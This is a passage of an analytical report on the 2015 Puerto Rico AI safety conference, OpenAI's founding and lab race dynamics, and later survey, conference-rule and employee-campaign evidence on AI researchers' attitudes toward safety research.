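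MIRI estimated that in mid-2014 fewer than five people were working full-time on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Growth from such a low base could have had several causes. Bostrom's book was already drawing attention to the subject, and *Timeline of AI safety* dates a rise in mainstream interest to 2014, before the conference. Progress in deep learning would also have made safety problems seem less remote. The conference probably made it easier to found new groups, because founders could point to eminent supporters, but some of those groups would likely have appeared anyway.

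### Objections to setting an agenda by invitation

Some scholars see FLI's invitation-only conferences as a way of promoting longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a major priority today. The San Juan programme was broader, since half of the main sessions dealt with economics and law. But the guest list limited whose concerns were heard. The speakers on jobs came from MIT, Oxford and the consultancy McKinsey, and nobody on the programme represented a trade union.

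The grants also involved a small circle of people. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Soares, whose institute had submitted two proposals, shared a house with two analysts at GiveWell, the charity evaluator that then ran Open Philanthropy's work. The Open Philanthropy staff did not think the panel had unduly favoured either insiders or mainstream academics. Even so, a researcher who was not invited to the conference and later saw money go to people who were might reasonably see the new norm as a clique's preference. That would make it harder to change what the whole field wanted. Confidentiality helped people speak freely in San Juan, but it also kept outsiders from judging how real the consensus was.

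### OpenAI and the dispute over the race

In December 2015, eleven months after the conference, Musk, Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory that became one of DeepMind's main rivals. Ilya Sutskever, who had attended the conference and signed the letter, left Google to lead its research. Part of the motive was concern about who would control advanced AI. In a May 2015 email included in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman told Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did so first. Google owned DeepMind, and DeepMind's founders had helped to organise the conference. Shared concern about safety had evidently not created enough trust for OpenAI's founders to consider a second laboratory unnecessary.

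According to OpenAI (2024), the new laboratory's leaders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computing power, and that summer they and Musk agreed that the next step was to create a for-profit company.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher who had been on the panel in the same session as Musk, later blamed OpenAI's launch for ruining an early spirit of cooperation. In *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, a LessWrong discussion of his remarks, some commenters argued that two leading laboratories are harder to coordinate than one, and that OpenAI had attracted more competitors and investment by publishing its methods. Others thought that rivals would have appeared anyway. One pointed out that DeepMind had more resources. If it had been the first to release a large language model like GPT-3, there might have been less time between seeing what advanced AI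 would look like and having it. Defenders also mentioned the safety researchers OpenAI had employed, but a critic replied that they could probably have worked at DeepMind.

Much of this dispute depends on how soon another serious competitor would have emerged without OpenAI. If one would have emerged within a few months, founding OpenAI made little difference to the race. If it would have taken five years, the founders gave up time in which a very small field of safety research could have grown. Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI in 2026, as reported in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*, but the case was about whether OpenAI had kept to its non-profit mission, so it did not settle whether founding it had been wise.

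It is even harder to judge how much of this to blame on the Puerto Rico conference. If the people there were already convinced, the conference did not create the concern behind either the grants or OpenAI. But if it made safety respectable, as some advocates say, it probably also made it more respectable to start a laboratory in the name of safety. Others have since started such laboratories. Dario Amodei, who helped Open Philanthropy review the first grant applications, later worked at OpenAI and then left to co-found Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors.

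This exposes a gap in Baum's argument. He asks how to make developers want beneficial AI, but those who strongly want it may decide to build it before someone less careful does. The earlier illustration with 100 research groups has the same gap, since it counts every willing group as a gain and ignores that a willing newcomer may make the others hurry. Advice to stop talking about a race is unlikely to be enough when each developer trusts its own intentions more than its rivals'.

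### What one case without a comparison group can show

The conference and its aftermath showed that many leading AI researchers would publicly endorse safety research, and that hundreds of teams would apply for money to do it. Neither was obvious beforehand. The meeting's contribution to the field's later growth is harder to determine, because there is no comparable field that went without such a meeting. Comparing the field before and after would not help much either, since Bostrom's book and the advances in deep learning came at about the same time.

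The grants programme offers a better comparison. FLI invited about 75 teams to submit full proposals and funded 37. Teams just above and just below the cut-off were presumably similar, so if the funded ones went on to publish much more safety research, the money would be the most likely reason. The projects added through Open Philanthropy's contribution would be especially useful, because its staff thought the programme would very probably have rejected them otherwise. But there were fewer than 40 unsuccessful finalists, so only a large difference could be distinguished from chance. The comparison would also measure the effect of a grant, an outside reward, rather than the effect of seeing respected colleagues agree. To measure the second effect, the organisers of a future meeting could list twice as many suitable guests as they need, invite half of them at random, and ask everyone on the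 list a year later what they work on and what they think their colleagues believe.

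## What surveys, conference rules and employee action showed later

Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, counted 61 citations of Baum's 2017 paper by May 2026. GCRI cited the paper to the White House, but no laboratory, funder or conference appears to have based a policy on it. Later changes among AI researchers are therefore useful for judging whether Baum was right, but hardly for judging his influence. Most of this evidence bears on his claims only indirectly, because nobody collected it to test them.

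### Support for safety research

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveys people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. It asks some of them how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with how much it does now. AI safety research here means work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than making them more capable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports how many of those asked wanted it prioritised more.

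| Survey | People answering this question | Response rate for the whole survey | Wanted more priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 167 | Somewhat above the 2023 rate | 49% |
| 2022 | 263 | 17% | 68% |
| 2023 | 1,329 | 15% | 70% |

With samples of this size, chance could produce a difference of about 10 points between 2016 and 2022, so the rise of 19 points is probably real. The further rise of 2 points could easily be chance. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, after the second survey had closed, so most of the increase came before chatbots made AI a household subject. That timing is as consistent with six years of rapid technical progress as with a slow change in norms of the kind Baum wanted.

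Few of those invited took part, and they may have been more concerned than the rest. If only half of the non-participants in 2023 wanted more priority for safety, the share among everyone invited would be 53 percent. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, gives reasons to doubt that the bias is large. The 2023 invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and 95 percent of those who began the survey finished it. The median probability given for human extinction or a similar disaster was 5 percent, both in the full sample and among respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines. That comparison covers extinction risk, though, not how much priority safety should get. AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

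The bigger limitation is that respondents can want society to do more without doing anything themselves. The same survey included a problem raised by Stuart Russell, that an advanced AI may do exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. In 2023, 54 percent of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Yet respondents did not generally think that working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI. Many researchers apparently approve of safety work but see no particular reason to do it themselves, which is well short of Russell's hope that they would treat safety as part of their job.

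AI Impacts' 2023 survey bears on Baum's advice to begin with near-term issues. Half of the respondents saw an extra example of safety research, about bias in AI systems, and it made no difference to how much priority they wanted safety research to have. This is no evidence that mentioning present harms wins extra support, though the test is weak because everyone also saw four other examples.

### Surveys that seem to disagree

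The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes, "our survey suggests not". The UCL team asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI, and only about 3 percent put existential risks first. According to AI Impacts, the survey had a response rate of 4 percent, and the team did not make clear how it chose whom to invite. AI Impacts was defending its own survey against a rival, but its response rate was much higher.

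The two results can be reconciled, because someone can think that AI has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and still worry most about something nearly certain, such as fake videos. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 86 percent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. An open question about a single greatest worry measures what comes to mind first. The UCL result is probably more useful to an advocate choosing how to start a conversation, and it supports Baum's preference for starting with present harms.

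Opinion may since have moved further. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. In 2023, when AI Impacts asked researchers what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35 percent chose a slower pace and 39 percent a faster one. The two surveys' questions differ too much for the results to show a trend, and "slowing or stopping" combines two different positions. Still, majority support for either would have been surprising in 2015, when the signatories of FLI's open letter asked only for more research.

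Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI*, worried that scientists who expect AI to do harm will treat it as a lost cause and leave its development to others. They cited a Pew study in which 56 percent of AI experts expected AI to have positive effects on society, but they found researchers in other fields much more pessimistic. If they are right, a strong stigma against harmful AI could drive away some of the people Baum most wanted in the field.

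### Stated goals and published work

Baum's *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017) identified 45 projects to build AGI in 30 countries. Most said they aimed to benefit humanity or advance knowledge, but most were not active on AGI safety. GCRI's 2020 update counted 72 projects.

These surveys relied heavily on public information, so a small project that worked on safety without advertising it could look inactive. Even so, the gap between goals and activity is a problem for Baum's argument. He wanted researchers to want beneficial AI, and many of the projects' developers already said they did. Either these claims were publicity or the developers sincerely believed that their systems would be good for people without special effort. Persuading developers who believed this means changing their beliefs about danger more than their values, which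 a norm in favour of benefiting society would not necessarily do.

Publications are a rough measure of what researchers do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 1,780 papers on AI safety from all years up to July 2025. By comparison, AI Impacts found contact details for about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues in about one year. The collection of safety papers omits blog posts, where much safety research first appears, and papers about safety in a single application. But even if the true number of papers were three times as large, safety would be a small part of the field's output, despite the 70 percent who want more safety research.

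### The impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering ethical questions and likely effects on society. This is one of the few rules about social impact that a large part of the field has had to follow. It should have been easier to accept than a law because the organisers were researchers themselves. They also enforced it lightly, telling authors that reviewers would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, and that those submitting theoretical work could simply write that they foresaw no consequences for society. In 2021 they replaced the statement with a checklist, in which one of many questions was whether the authors had discussed possible negative effects.

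Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a sample of the 2020 statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. Some authors discussed bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, and some suggested ways to reduce harm. Ashurst and colleagues (2022) collected the statements from all the 2020 papers for *AI Ethics Statements* and concluded that such a requirement needs better incentives and clearer guidance.

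The statements show that authors complied and that some took the task seriously, but they cannot show why. A researcher who has come to care about social effects may write the same paragraph as one who wants to get a paper accepted. Abuhamad and Rheault surveyed researchers about their reactions in 2020, but opinions collected in the first year cannot show whether a habit formed.

The change to a checklist made a better test possible. If the rule had altered what authors wanted, many would have kept writing full discussions after 2021, when a tick and a short pointer were enough. If they had written discussions only to comply, the discussions would have fallen to roughly their level before 2020. A fall below that level would be a backfire in Baum's sense. Anyone could make this comparison from the published papers, ideally for authors who published at NeurIPS both before and after the requirement.

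The opinion surveys already make a large backfire unlikely. The 2022 survey went to people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, a similar conference, after the 2020 experiment, and they supported safety research much more than respondents had in 2016. Some authors may have resented the paperwork, but this evidently did not turn the field against safety research. However, there was so little enforcement that authors had few reasons for resentment.

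### Project Maven and Google's reversal

Project Maven was a US Defense Department programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter objecting to the company's part in it, and some resigned. Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

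This is strong evidence that researchers' and engineers' motives can change what a company does, because nobody outside Google had forced it to stop. It also shows a conflict between two of Baum's suggestions. He wanted to enlist the military as an ally that needs safe AI, but these employees thought working for the military was itself the harm. An advocate who followed his advice on allies could have lost the support of the people who already cared most about the effects of their work.

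The employees' success was limited. The Defense Department continued Maven with other contractors, so the protest mainly changed who did the work. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, one of the DeepMind founders who had helped organise the San Juan conference, explained the new principles in a post with his colleague James Manyika. They cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead.

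Google itself cited competition as its reason for changing a norm it had published. That may not be the whole reason, since military contracts had also become more attractive and respectable after Russia invaded Ukraine. The pledge lasted less than seven years. Unlike the lasting norms Baum cited, it had no laws behind it, only the company's word and the bargaining power of its staff.

### Employees who ask for rules

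A later campaign, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), was aimed at government. In it, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warned that automating AI research could make progress too fast for people to understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing this work. Company leaders signed as well as staff, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

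Askell, Brundage and Hadfield had anticipated this complaint in a theoretical paper, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that competition could lead companies to invest less in safety than the companies themselves would like. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They assumed that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but acknowledged that this might not be true of AI.

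A small invented example shows how motives and rules interact. Two companies each choose to take care or to rush, and the table gives the value of each outcome to one of them.

| | Rival takes care | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company takes care | 10 | 2 |
| Company rushes | 12 | 5 |

Rushing is better by 2 if the rival takes care and by 3 if the rival rushes. Both companies therefore rush and get 5 each, although they would each get 10 if both took care. If the people in charge value careful work for its own sake, that adds an amount *v* to the top row. If *v* is below 2, the company still rushes. If *v* is above 3, it takes care whatever the rival does. Between 2 and 3, it takes care only if it expects the rival to do the same.

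A penalty for rushing has the same effect as *v*. A company with no concern for safety needs a penalty of more than 3 to take care whatever its rival does, but if *v* is 1, a penalty just above 2 is enough. So the effects of persuasion and regulation add up, much as Baum thought. In the middle range, companies may need only a reliable way to know what their rivals are doing. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*, writing that it helps to establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. The problem gets harder with many companies, because one with a low *v* can make the others rush.

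Askell and colleagues wrote that Microsoft called for regulation of facial recognition in 2018, saying the technology could harm privacy and political freedom. TechRadar reported in *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* that several chief executives of AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, after one of Anthropic's leading researchers resigned.

Such requests fit badly with Baum's picture of rules as something outsiders impose on unwilling developers. They are good evidence that developers would accept some constraints, but weaker evidence of how they would react to the details. The employees asked for the means to slow down but did not commit anyone to using them. Large companies can also afford to comply with regulation more easily than newcomers can, so their leaders have a commercial as well as a moral reason to support it. Rivals abroad may refuse. China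 called the September campaign a "Cold War tactic", and CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thought a slowdown could be harder to agree on than the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties.

### Whether concern for present harms widened

In 2018 Baum divided people who wanted attention paid to AI's effects into "presentists", concerned with existing systems, and "futurists", concerned with radically more powerful ones. He thought their dispute wasted energy, and that the division that mattered was between researchers who build AI for its intellectual interest and those who build it to benefit society. He also expected concern about present harms to grow to include the long term.

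In March 2023 the signatories of another FLI letter called on AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two of their co-authors on a well-known paper about the harms of language models responded that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected present ones, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. They agreed with some of its recommendations, including ways to label synthetic media. Baum wanted to build on this kind of overlap between the two camps, but it did not prevent the quarrel. These critics had reflected on the ethics of AI for years without coming to share FLI's priorities.

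Prominent critics are a poor guide to what ordinary researchers think, however. For each of eleven possible harms in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, more than 30 percent of respondents thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The harms included biased hiring and AI systems with the wrong goals becoming very powerful. Respondents also rated Russell's problem as more important than respondents had in 2016. This is consistent with the widening Baum predicted, but AI Impacts did not follow the same people over time, so the results cannot show that anyone moved from one concern to the other. The survey's data are public, so researchers could start by checking whether respondents who worry more about bias also worry more about losing control of AI. A strong positive correlation would be some evidence against the idea that one concern displaces the other.

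Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared their 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 papers from the two main conferences on AI ethics. The ethics papers focused more on injustice and harms that had already occurred, and the safety papers more on risks from future capabilities. Researchers in both groups were concerned about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. This overlap is more informative than the differences, some of which result from drawing the two sets of papers from different sources. But an overlap in subject matter is little evidence of whether the two groups cooperate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe relations between them as having become more contentious in recent years. Their main recommendation, to work on problems that both sides share, is close to the one Baum made in 2018.
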